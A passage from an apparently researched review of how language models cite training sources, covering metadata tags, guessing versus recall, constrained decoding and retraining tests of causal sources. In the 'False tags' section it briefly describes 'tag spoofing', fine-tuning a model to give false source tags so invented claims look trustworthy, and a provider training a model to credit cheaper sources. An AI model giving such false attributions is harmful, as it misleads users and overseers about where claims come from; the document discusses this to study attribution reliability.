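Some developers already label their pretraining data by source, but for reasons other than citation. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, a method that places each web page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more data.

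Users can also steer the model with the labels. Putting a trivia site's address before each question raised the model's score on a test of common sense from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model produce toxic text much less often. Even a made-up address can work if it suggests the right kind of site.

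None of this teaches the model to name a source. The model learns to predict the text from the label, as it does when an identifier comes at the start of a BioCite document, but citation requires predicting the label from the text. A model trained with MeCo might imitate the sailor's blog when given the blog's address, but it was not trained to produce that address after a sentence about Marrick Point.

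Training the model to predict the address doesn't help if the address still comes first. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose developers began each text with a line giving its type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict this line as well as the text. Because the line came first, predicting it taught the model only how common each label is. The developers later dropped the requirement, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use the labels.

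A model trained this way holds indirect information about sources. Software could use Bayes' rule to find the most likely source of a text by placing each candidate address before it, measuring how probable the text becomes, and adjusting for how common the address is. But this takes a separate run for every candidate, and the model doesn't do it when a user asks for a source.

Putting labels at the start of training texts can even make a model worse at recognizing where a short text came from. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five two-way choices, which served as its labels. For some models, they put three or all five labels before half of the training strings. They then used probes to test whether the labels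 could be read from a model's internal activity when it was given only the string.

After five tokens, the probes did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but clearly better than chance on the model trained without any. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens. The early gap likely arose because inferring a label from the text doesn't reduce the loss when the label is already in the input. Chatbot answers to factual questions are often short, so this weakness would affect the very cases where users want a source.

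Labels may help with longer texts. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used probes to identify who wrote newspaper articles from at most their first 100 tokens. The probes did better on models trained with web addresses than on an ordinary model.

When the label comes after the text, the model learns to predict the label from the text, rather than the reverse. Fan and colleagues placed a two-digit quality score after each document, and the model learned to predict the score very accurately. Quality is easier to infer from a text than origin, so this doesn't show that the model could predict addresses equally well. Developers also have a reason to prefer labels at the start, because training then takes less data. With addresses at the start, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. With the best labels at the end, it needed 80 billion.

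### How fine can the tags be?

Labels need different levels of detail for speeding up training and for tracing behaviour. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that web addresses sped up training but broad topic and quality labels did not. The follow-up found that detailed topic and quality labels also sped it up. Gao and colleagues got similar results when they replaced addresses with meaningless codes, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

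A more detailed tag is more informative but harder to predict. Mo and colleagues replaced the single TOFU tag with 199 tags, one for each invented author, and the BeaverTails tag with 14 tags for kinds of harm. They report that DebugLM still traced answers more accurately than methods that compare the wording or meaning of an answer with the training data. The author test is close to citing a document, since each tag covers a small set of facts about one person. But the invented authors are distinct and the questions often name them, so the tags barely overlap.

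Real sources often overlap. Hundreds of news sites may carry the same agency report, and one web page may appear in several datasets. Suppose a passage occurs three times in provider A's data and once in provider B's, each time with that provider's tag. Training loss is lowest when the model gives A's tag a probability of 75% and B's 25%. If the system always reports the most probable tag, it will always credit A. Similar sources are hard to tell apart even when they share no passages. Wang and colleagues' method identified the correct source 90.8% of the time among ten categories of Wikipedia-based text, but only 60.2% of the time among ten news outlets.

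An answer can also combine facts from two sources. Mo and colleagues tested this by training models on questions that each came from one tagged source, then asking questions that required two. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The success rate was 99.6% for Llama-3-8B and 99.8% for Qwen-3-8B, but only 30.1% and 21.3% of the answers, respectively, were right. The models could usually name the right sources even when they could not combine their contents.

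The scoring was also lenient, because it ignored any wrong tags among the ten. Someone choosing at random from five tags would pick both correct ones within ten tries 79% of the time. When the researchers made Llama-3-8B choose its most probable words almost every time, its success rate fell to 82.1%. Developers with access to the model's probabilities could accept every tag whose probability is above a threshold instead of sampling repeatedly.

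Nobody has shown that tags work for millions of overlapping sources, which tagging every website would require. Mo and colleagues leave this question open and warn that so many tags might exceed the model's capacity or interfere with one another. WASA has enough possible marks for 60 million providers, but its accuracy fell to about a third with 500 providers. Lu and colleagues exclude single documents because each contains too little text to learn from.

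### False tags

A model learns a false tag as easily as a true one, because the training objective doesn't depend on whether the tag is correct. If a developer labels forum posts as a medical journal, which could happen through a record-keeping mistake, the model will learn to credit the journal for what forum users wrote. Mo and colleagues also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone deliberately fine-tunes a model to give false tags so that invented claims look trustworthy. An outsider without the training data would have no direct way to check the tags.

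Anyone who obtains a sentence with an invisible mark can copy the hidden characters into other text, which then appears to come from that provider, or delete them to avoid giving credit. To counter tampering, Lu and colleagues suggest removing any mark from the text and having the model generate a new one. On research papers, GPT-2 Large then named the right provider 71.6% of the time, only slightly less often than before. It was right 66.3% of the time after another model had paraphrased the text.

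This remedy depends on the company that runs the model, since only it can generate the new mark. Lu and colleagues assume the company is honest. If it had to pay providers according to how often their marks appeared, it would have a financial reason to train the model to credit someone cheaper.

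## Is a correct citation remembered or guessed?

Even when nobody has tampered with the labels, a model can guess the right tag or title, because the wording of a question often reveals the source. A question about symptoms suggests a medical dataset, and a question about Virginia Woolf suggests an article called "Virginia Woolf". The best evidence of memory comes from BioCite, where a small model learned to cite documents by random numbers. Titles and dataset tags are easier to guess, and most tests that use them don't fully rule out guessing.

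### Why the difference matters

A model recalls a source when it relies on a link between fact and identifier that it learned in training. It guesses when it infers a suitable identifier from the wording. Suppose the sailor's blog post about Marrick Point is titled "Marrick Point Light: A History". A model could pick that title from a list without having read the post. If the title were "Notes from a Wet Tuesday", only a model that remembered the link could pick it reliably.

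Good results on documents with descriptive titles are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on other documents. A model that guesses can also cite a document it never trained on, if the title is on the permitted list. Even a correct guess is no evidence of where the model learned the fact.

One way to measure guessing is to test how well a method does without access to the model's memory. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) did this for methods that try to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. On eight published test sets, classifiers that did not use the model beat the best existing methods, because the texts from inside and outside the training data had differences that made them easy to tell apart.

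### Surnames in BioCite

BioCite's identifiers contain the first three letters of people's surnames, so a question about Adelyn West hints at identifiers containing "wes". Khalifa and colleagues reasoned that a model relying on this hint would suggest much the same documents for everyone called West. They took the model's top ten identifiers for each question and compared the lists for 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname. For two lists A and B, the overlap is

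J(A, B) = (number of identifiers in both lists) / (number of identifiers in either list).

The average overlap was 0.08. Two lists of ten overlap by 0.05 if they share one identifier and by 0.11 if they share two, so a typical pair shared one or two.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't merely matching surnames, but some kinds of guessing would also produce a low overlap. Each surname appears in about 540 documents. If a model picked ten of those at random for each question, the lists for two questions with the same surname would share 10 × 10 / 540 ≈ 0.19 identifiers on average, for an overlap of about 0.01. The test rules out a model that gives the same few candidates for everyone named West, but not one that narrows the candidates to documents containing the surname and then picks more or less at random.

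The model's accuracy is better evidence that it remembers citations. Picking at random among 540 documents would be right 0.2% of the time, whereas the model ranked the right document first for nearly half of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it still did so 39.8% of the time. A question about Lora Johnston's employer contains no clue to a number like 53476421, so the model must have learned the link in training. Accuracy was only 7.5 points higher with surname identifiers, and part of that gain may come from letters being easier to learn than digits.

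The overlap test would be more useful if it compared questions about the same person that are answered in different documents. A model that remembers individual facts, and not just which documents mention a person, should rank a different identifier first for each question.

### Titles that resemble the claim

Huang and colleagues tested for guessing on RepliQA, a collection of invented documents. They had used a language model to give the documents more descriptive titles, which makes guessing easier. They had trained the tested model with their Active Indexing method, which uses generated questions and answers that link facts to titles. For each test question, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how close in meaning they were to the question and its answer, then grouped the questions by the rank of the correct title.

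| Group | Average rank of the correct title | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |
| All questions | 208 | 46.7% |

Precision fell by about 16 points as the titles became less helpful, then levelled off at 40%. For more than 90% of the questions, some wrong title resembled the claim more closely than the correct one. A model that always cited the closest title would therefore be right less than 10% of the time, so this model must have learned something about the documents themselves.

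A language model may guess better than similarity in meaning does, so a fairer comparison is a model that can choose from the titles but was not trained on the documents. Without document training, the same 7-billion-parameter model had a citation precision of 0.9% on RepliQA, though it chose from a longer list that also covered other collections. Guessing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 40%.

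The trained model seems to guess when its memory fails. Asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to communications technology, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the right document, "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward". In another case, the model correctly remembered the date of the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season but apparently guessed the source. It cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which can't have contained the answer because the Wikipedia articles in the training corpus date from August 2019.

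### The Wikipedia shortcut

Wikipedia citations are a poor test of recall because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, which often appears in the question or answer. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers from Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model had a citation precision of 20.0% with no further training on the documents. Training it on the documents with a title after each one raised this only to 24.1%.

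The shortcut is clearer on TriviaQA, where a model with about 1 billion parameters cited the right article 59.6% of the time but gave the right answer only 34.7% of the time. If a question asks when Virginia Woolf published *A Room of One's Own*, a model can name a suitable article without knowing the year. Further training on Wikipedia articles and their titles left citation precision almost unchanged, at 61.4%.

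Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had also memorized Wikipedia titles in pretraining. When they trained their 3-billion-parameter model on titled documents, its citation precision on ASQA rose from 3.7% to 17.1%, while its answer score rose only from 15.9% to 16.5%. The model may have learned which titles exist, which could help it cite correctly, without learning much about what the documents contain.

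A stricter test is whether a model can supply details that the question doesn't reveal. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models descriptions of 68 findings in economics and finance, without search, and asked which paper each came from. Proprietary models got the title, at least one author and the journal all correct 22.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% for open models. A model is unlikely to guess all three, though it might guess a prestigious journal. Naming the paper was not consistently linked to getting the direction of its finding right, which suggests that models can store a finding and its source separately.

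### A classifier that never sees the model's memory

Dataset tags raise the same problem. Mo and colleagues compared DebugLM with a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, which they trained on the same five datasets to recognize which one an answer came from. The classifier had no access to the larger model's weights.

| Test | Model that wrote the answers | DebugLM | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
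| One of five datasets | Llama-3-8B | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| One of five datasets | Qwen-3-8B | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Two sources combined | Llama-3-8B | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| Two sources combined | Qwen-3-8B | 99.8% | 94.5% |

The classifier did better than DebugLM on the five datasets, even though it was given only the answer and DebugLM had both the question and the answer when it chose its tag. Because the text of an answer was enough to identify its dataset, DebugLM's high score doesn't show that it recalled where it learned the answer. The classifier may have used more than wording, though, since it had trained on the same data and could have memorized names from it.

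Classifiers can often tell which dataset a text came from, even when people can't see how. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish six sources, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, and it was right 98.25% of the time. It scored 74.8% on three similar collections of web pages, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. On two of those collections, the classifier scored 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. After a language model had rewritten the texts and simplified their formatting, a classifier still scored 66%. So developers can't assume a label is hard to guess just because they see no clue to it.

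DebugLM may also have outperformed the classifier on combined sources because only DebugLM was given the question. Each question drew on two sources, but fewer than a third of the generated answers were correct, so many may have contained little trace of one source or the other. Mo and colleagues would need to give the classifier the questions too before they could attribute the difference to DebugLM's memory.

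Another of their tests has the same weakness. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and told the models to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still traced most answers correctly, while the comparison methods' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to almost 0%. But those methods received only the letter, which contains almost no information, while DebugLM could read the whole question, so the gap doesn't prove Mo and colleagues' claim that DebugLM has truly learned where its knowledge came from. The test does show that DebugLM wasn't relying on format, because WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset in its training, and it didn't label everything WMDP.

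DebugLM's perfect score on reworded questions also doesn't rule out name recognition, because the right tag was TOFU for all 576 of them. The published example asks which award the invented author Jaime Vasquez won. A model that had only linked the name Vasquez to TOFU would give the right tag, and would probably give it for a false claim about Vasquez too. The version with a separate numbered tag for each author provides better evidence of memory, because nothing about Vasquez suggests one number over another.

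### What constrained decoding hides

Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. both used constrained decoding, which allows the model to output only identifiers on a fixed list. When the model would otherwise have invented a source, it instead cites a real document that is the wrong source.

The list also makes guessing easier. Choosing one of 6,822 titles takes about log₂ 6,822 ≈ 13 yes-or-no decisions. Once the model has written a few distinctive words, only one title may still fit, and the software fills in the rest. A perfectly worded title therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

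The restriction can introduce errors of its own, because the software usually checks one word at a time without looking ahead. Suppose the permitted titles are *Harbour Lights*, *Harbour Law* and *Marsh Birds*, and the model gives these probabilities before the restriction:

| Title | Probability | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| *Harbour Master* | 0.50 | No |
| *Marsh Birds* | 0.40 | Yes |
| *Harbour Lights* | 0.08 | Yes |
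| *Harbour Law* | 0.02 | Yes |

The best permitted choice is *Marsh Birds*, but "Harbour" is the more probable first word, at 0.60, so software that takes the most probable word at each step will end up with *Harbour Lights*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that restricting a model in this way distorts its probabilities even if its relevance estimates for every possible document are exact. The problem disappears if the model learned from exactly the documents on the list. Source-aware training should therefore reduce the distortion, but may not remove it, because a pretrained model has also learned many titles that aren't on the list.

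Short titles also have an unfair advantage, because a title's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink as the title gets longer. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a system that ranks "War" above "The Napoleonic Wars". The same bias may have contributed to the "Copenhagen" error, since the correct title was "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen".

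Misattributed citations are harder to notice than invented ones. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for dissertation examiners, ranks real papers that don't support the claim as the hardest of three levels to detect, because an examiner often has to read the full text. According to Rao and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2026 that automated checks were almost perfect when the cited source was freely available, but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. Readers who can't see a model's training documents are in a similar position.

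Developers could recover some of the lost warning by recording how much probability the software removed. In the example above, half the probability belonged to a title that wasn't on the list, which is a good reason to mark the citation as doubtful or leave it out.

### How to separate recall from guessing

A direct test would use invented documents with descriptive titles and, before training, swap the titles within randomly chosen pairs. A document about Boston's internet access might then be called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". The other documents would keep their original titles. After training, a model that recalls the link between document and title would cite the Boston document by its Copenhagen title, while a model that guesses would choose the title that fits the content. Constrained decoding wouldn't hide the difference, because both titles are on the list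 of allowed outputs.

Suppose the model recalls the link for a share r of questions, and otherwise guesses the fitting title with probability g. Then

- for ordinary documents, the share of correct citations is r + (1 − r)g;
- for swapped documents, the model gives the assigned title with probability r and the fitting one with probability (1 − r)g.

Suppose the model is right on 50% of questions about ordinary documents. On questions about documents with swapped titles, it gives the assigned title 30% of the time and the title that fits the content 20% of the time. Recall then accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points. This probably underestimates recall, because a misleading title is harder to learn, and a model that faintly remembers it may still give the one that fits.

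The example questions used in instruction tuning would need to include swapped documents in the same proportion. Otherwise, they would teach the model that the fitting title is always right. The test questions should cover only documents without example questions. If a second model is trained with different swaps, its citations should change to match.

The collection should also include documents that resemble the right one but don't support the answer. A model that remembers only the topic or the person would often cite one of these instead. *DataDignity* (2026) built such "anti-documents" to test methods that search a collection for the source of an answer, and they would work here too.

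In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used random assignment to test a simpler kind of memory. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings and split them into groups. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on two of the groups, one after the other, then taught it to say which training stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names that had not appeared in the example questions used to teach it this, compared with 50% for guessing. The names contained no clue, so the model must have drawn on a trace left by training. But that trace mostly reflected how recently the model had seen a name, and the model had never trained on source labels.

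Memory for single facts was much weaker. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each, probes of the model's internal activity could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time. After 30 more passes over all the data mixed together, this trace was gone, but the trace for whole people was still detectable.

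## Does the cited document cause the model's knowledge?

A model can correctly cite a document for a fact that it learned elsewhere. Web pages repeat one another, so the model may have learned the fact from another page earlier in training. To test whether the cited page caused the answer, an experimenter would remove the page from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the answer changes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on documents that a model cited. Existing results on self-citation mostly measure whether the cited document supports the answer.

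### Remove the document and retrain

Let D be the training data, d one document in it, and a the model's answer to a question q. The effect of the document on the answer is

effect(d) = log P(a | q; trained on D) − log P(a | q; trained on D without d).

If the effect is clearly positive, d is a causal source. Worledge and colleagues also propose a version based on meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If retraining without a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", that document contributed to the original answer. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. The two versions can give different results, since a document may raise an answer's probability from 80% to 90% without changing which answer the model gives.

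Training also involves chance, so a single comparison isn't enough. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) repeated the same stretch of training on the same data in the same order and still got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors. Averaging over many runs takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages from a training set of only 1,024, and with 50 repetitions this took 2,550 training runs.

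### Forty copies and two rare pages

Suppose 42 pages in the training data give 1874 as the date of the lighthouse at Marrick Point. Forty are copies of a sailor's blog post, and the other two are a parish newsletter and a keeper's obituary. When a user asks for the date and a source, the model answers 1874 and cites the obituary, which does give the date.

Suppose also that a model trained on n pages stating the date gives "1874" a probability of (n + 0.02) / (n + 2). The rule is invented, but it is realistic in that a model trained on no such pages still gives the correct year a 1% probability, and each extra page raises the probability by less than the one before.

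| Removed before retraining | Pages left | Probability of "1874" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 95.5% |
| The obituary | 41 | 95.4% |
| One copy of the blog post | 41 | 95.4% |
| The obituary and the newsletter | 40 | 95.3% |
| All forty copies of the blog post | 2 | 50.5% |
| All 42 pages | 0 | 1.0% |

Removing the obituary from the training data lowers the probability of the correct date by a tenth of a point, which no experiment would detect. The citation is correct, but the model would have learned the date without the obituary. Removing any single copy of the blog post makes just as little difference, so an experimenter who tested one page at a time would conclude that none of the pages had taught the model the date.

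The test therefore has to cover groups of documents. Treating the forty copies as one source makes sense, and removing them together roughly halves the probability. On the real web, deciding which pages belong in a group is harder because pages rarely cite their sources.

A page's effect also depends on what else is in the data. Once the blog copies are gone, removing the obituary lowers the probability from 50.5% to 34.0%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, accounts for this by averaging a page's effect over every order in which the pages could be added. All 42 pages count equally here, so each gets an equal share of the 94.5-point rise, or 2.25 points, and the 40 copies together get 90. That might be a fair basis for paying authors, but a developer who wants the model to forget the date still has to remove all 42 pages.

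Removing the obituary from the training data would change the citation, because the model could no longer have learned its title. The obituary is a cause of the citation but has little effect on the answer, so an experimenter has to check separately whether removing it changes the answer.

The same problem arises with text in a prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out that a passage can support an answer and still get a score near zero, because the model learned the fact in training and answers correctly without the passage. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) makes a similar point about long documents, where hiding one passage may not change the answer if another passage repeats the fact.

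Many real facts have several sources. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched for these sources in the 97 million web documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models. For each question from two standard sets, they took the top 100 results of a keyword search, kept those containing the answer, and used a language model to check that each one actually answered the question. Of the questions with at least one such document, most had 20 or fewer, and some had more than 50. These counts are probably too low, because the search stopped at 100 results and required the exact wording of the answer.

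The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting documents as on questions with five or fewer. So any single document tends to matter least for the facts a model is most likely to get right.

### The case for self-citation

Khalifa and colleagues aim to make a model cite the documents "from which it acquired its relevant parametric knowledge", which is a causal goal. They argue that self-citation should be more faithful than search because it is "inherently tied to the model itself". The same weights hold the fact and the document's identifier, and the model learned both from the same text. A search engine would return the same page for any model that gave the same answer.

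A search result can be a poor guide to what a model relied on. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced facts in retrieved passages with false ones and asked the models again, to see whether their answers depended on the passages. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. An automated check of whether the passage supported the claim did no better than chance at finding these claims, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

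A model can make the same mistake when both the answer and the citation come from memory. Storing facts and titles in the same weights doesn't ensure that the model cites the document it learned a fact from. In the lighthouse example, the model learned the date mostly from the blog, but it also learned to associate the date with the obituary's title, so it can cite the obituary instead.

Self-citation has one advantage over search. If the model couldn't have guessed the identifier, a correct citation is good evidence that it trained on text linking the fact to that document. But the obituary was in the training data too, so a correct citation isn't evidence that the document caused the model's knowledge.

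### What the training rewards

Source-aware training rewards the model for naming a document that supports the answer, regardless of how the model learned the answer. If an example question about Marrick Point lists the obituary as its source, the model learns to cite the obituary even if it got the date from the blog.

Huang and colleagues also score citations by whether the cited document supports the answer. For long answers, a model would get a perfect score if it always cited a supporting document, even if it never cited the one it had learned from. For short answers, it would have to cite the document the question was written about, but the researchers did not test whether that document had affected the model.

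One of their experiments suggests that the model can cite a source for an answer without having recalled the answer itself. After training their 7-billion-parameter model with Active Indexing, they asked it about RepliQA's invented documents. The model ranked the right title first 66.4% of the time when they supplied the correct answer, and 54.2% of the time when it had to use its own answer, which was sometimes wrong. The model can evidently match a question and answer to a title wherever the answer came from, much as a search engine does.

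### When support and cause coincide

In BioCite, each fact appears in only one document, so a correctly cited document is also the source of the model's knowledge. Correct citations there don't show that the model could identify the causal document if several stated the same fact. When Khalifa and colleagues copied facts into several documents, they didn't test which copies the answers depended on.

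Huang and colleagues use more realistic documents, and in their tests the fact and the identifier can come from different texts. The table shows results for their 7-billion-parameter model after three kinds of training, each followed by instruction tuning.

| Documents | Score | No training on the documents | Documents with titles | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (ASQA) | Answers | 19.1% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
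| | Citation precision | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Scientific papers (SciQAG) | Answers | 65.9% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| | Citation precision | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents (RepliQA) | Answers | 24.2% | 24.8% | 31.9% |
| | Citation precision | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The clearest results are for scientific papers, where Active Indexing raised citation precision from 0.6% to 32.6% but hardly changed the answer score, which was graded by GPT-4.1. The model mostly learned to name papers for things it could already say. Some of those papers may have been in its original pretraining data, so a cited paper could still be a cause of what the model knows. But the argument for self-citation assumes that the model learns the fact and the identifier together, and here it didn't.

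The Wikipedia results have a similar problem. Most of these facts probably appeared in the model's original pretraining data, both in the Wikipedia articles and on many other pages. The model might therefore still be able to state a fact if Huang and colleagues removed the cited article from their own training set.

RepliQA avoids this problem because its documents are invented and newer than the model's original training data. But the model scored 24.2% on the questions without having seen the documents, so some of its correct answers must have been good guesses, and a correct citation for a guessed answer doesn't show that the cited document caused the answer.

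The RepliQA results also make it unclear what counts as the document. Training on the documents with their titles raised the answer score by only 0.6 points, while Active Indexing raised it by 7.7. Active Indexing adds 2.75 billion tokens of generated text to the original 390 million, so the model probably learned most of the new facts from the generated questions and answers. If a developer deleted a document but kept the questions and answers generated from it, the model might answer just as well. The fact would still have come from the document, so a fair test would remove both the document and the text generated from it.

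### Influence without support

A passage can also affect an answer without stating it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Passages that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52% on average. The passages their method ranked as most influential raised it by 0.90%, although many didn't state the fact.

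For example, when the model generated the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top-ranked passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. A passage like that may teach the model that orchestras are often named after cities in their own countries, but a model trained to cite supporting documents would not cite it.

An extra step at the end of training only roughly approximates removing a passage from the start, especially if the model already knows the fact well. Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages stated the fact more often in models that were larger and trained for longer. The mismatch between the passages that influence a model and those that state the fact may therefore be smaller in today's best models.

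### Removing groups of documents from open models

Researchers have removed groups of documents from the training of open models, though they chose the documents without asking the model for citations. Nadkarni and colleagues used two OLMo 2 models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They went back to an early point in pretraining, replaced some of the documents used in the next 150 to 500 steps, and retrained the models. They then tested the models on facts originally learned during those steps, such as the capital of France.

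They first replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for that type of question. They then replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which stopped the models from learning the facts at all but affected 17% to 44% of the documents. In both cases, accuracy on other facts barely changed.

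So documents that could state the fact were only part of the cause. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest the models may also have drawn on earlier training data or connected facts from several documents. The larger removal can't show which of the extra documents mattered.

A second experiment provides a baseline for judging self-citation. The team used a keyword search to find documents relevant to school science questions, replaced the best matches and retrained. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%; guessing would score about 25%. The search had no access to the model's weights, yet the documents it found clearly mattered as a group. If self-citation is better at finding causes, replacing the same number of documents cited by the model should lower accuracy more.

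*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closer to testing individual sources. It planted false facts in training data, for instance by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". It ranked the training examples with several outside methods, removed the top ten for each altered name and retrained the models. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often. A similar test of self-citation would instead remove the documents the model cites.

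### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test could use invented facts and a model trained to cite:

1. Write several thousand invented facts into documents with varied wording. Put some facts in one document, some in a few, and some in forty copies of one page and two rare ones. Give each document a random number as its identifier, so that the model can't guess it.
2. Train the model to cite, ask about every fact, and record its answers and sources.
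3. For each fact that the model answers correctly from several possible sources, toss a coin. Depending on the result, delete the fact either from the cited document or from an uncited one that also states it. Leave the rest of the document and its identifier in place.
4. Retrain from the same starting point and compare how far the probability of the original answer falls in the two groups.

If citations identify the causes of the model's knowledge, deleting a fact from the cited document should weaken the model's knowledge of it more than deleting it from another supporting document. The effect should be about the same if citations only identify documents that support the fact. If the second model still cites a document that no longer states the fact, it is probably choosing the citation by topic.

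For some facts, the experimenters should delete every statement of the fact from the training data, along with any questions generated from the documents, to measure how often the model still guesses the answer correctly. This matters because larger models in *FictionalQA* (2025) beat chance on multiple-choice questions about invented documents before training on any of them.

A single retraining can test thousands of unrelated facts at once, so the test would need only a few training runs rather than thousands. Facts with two to five sources would be the most informative. Under the rule in the lighthouse example, deleting one of three statements lowers the probability from 60.4% to 50.5%, a far larger drop than deleting one of 42. Facts with many copies would require removing several copies together.

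Other projects have already built most of the parts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted each invented fact in up to 50 differently worded documents to test methods that trace sources from outside the model (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes using a language model to write 200 to 300 short texts about each invented subject in each language. *DataDignity* trained nine models on invented articles and paraphrases of them, but it accepts any supporting version as the source and treats influence on the model as a separate question.

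The closest match to the retraining step is an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, where Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The comparison could be the version the model's developers had already released, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

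One exposure to a previously unseen document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with the document's held-out partner. The effect varied so much between documents that it was rarely enough to tell whether a particular one had been in the training data. About 89% of the average effect remained after the developers' full post-training.

The experiment also showed why the uncited documents in step 3 are necessary. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers like them. Without a matched comparison, a researcher could mistake this general improvement for the effect of a particular document.

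Banaei and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the documents' text. They didn't ask the model questions about the documents, and the documents had no identifiers for it to cite. Adding questions and identifiers would provide much of what is needed to test whether a cited document causes the model's knowledge, but the researchers would also have to retrain the model again without the facts in the documents it cited.

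## Can models tell how they arrived at an answer?

A model's citation would be better evidence of where its knowledge came from if the model had some access to how it produced the answer. The closest experiments test whether models can tell if an answer came from text in the prompt or from their own knowledge. They show that producing an answer leaves information the model can use afterwards. However, leading models are at best modestly better than chance at saying whether a user's suggestion changed their answer, though training improves this considerably.

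This question is much easier to answer than which training document the model learned a fact from. It has two possible answers instead of billions, and the supplied text is still in the model's context. An experimenter can also easily check the answer by deleting the text and asking again.

### What the model consults when asked for its source

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied source reports, which are a model's statements about whether an answer came from a supplied document or from its own knowledge. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question. After the model answered, they asked for the source, and it had to reply "context" or "knowledge". These are the usual results when the question is about the capital of France:

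| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

A model could produce such reports in at least three ways. It could reread the document, judge whether the answer fits what it knows, or use a trace left while it was answering.

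Such a trace could exist in the key-value cache. As a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. Attention uses the keys to select the relevant earlier tokens and draws information from their values. Software caches both to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the same question leaves different numbers in the cache after a document about Paris than after one about snow.

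Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with another document's, after the model had answered but before they asked it for the source. Neither edit changed any of the four models' reports. The models could still quote the replacement document when asked, so they had access to it but didn't base their reports on it.

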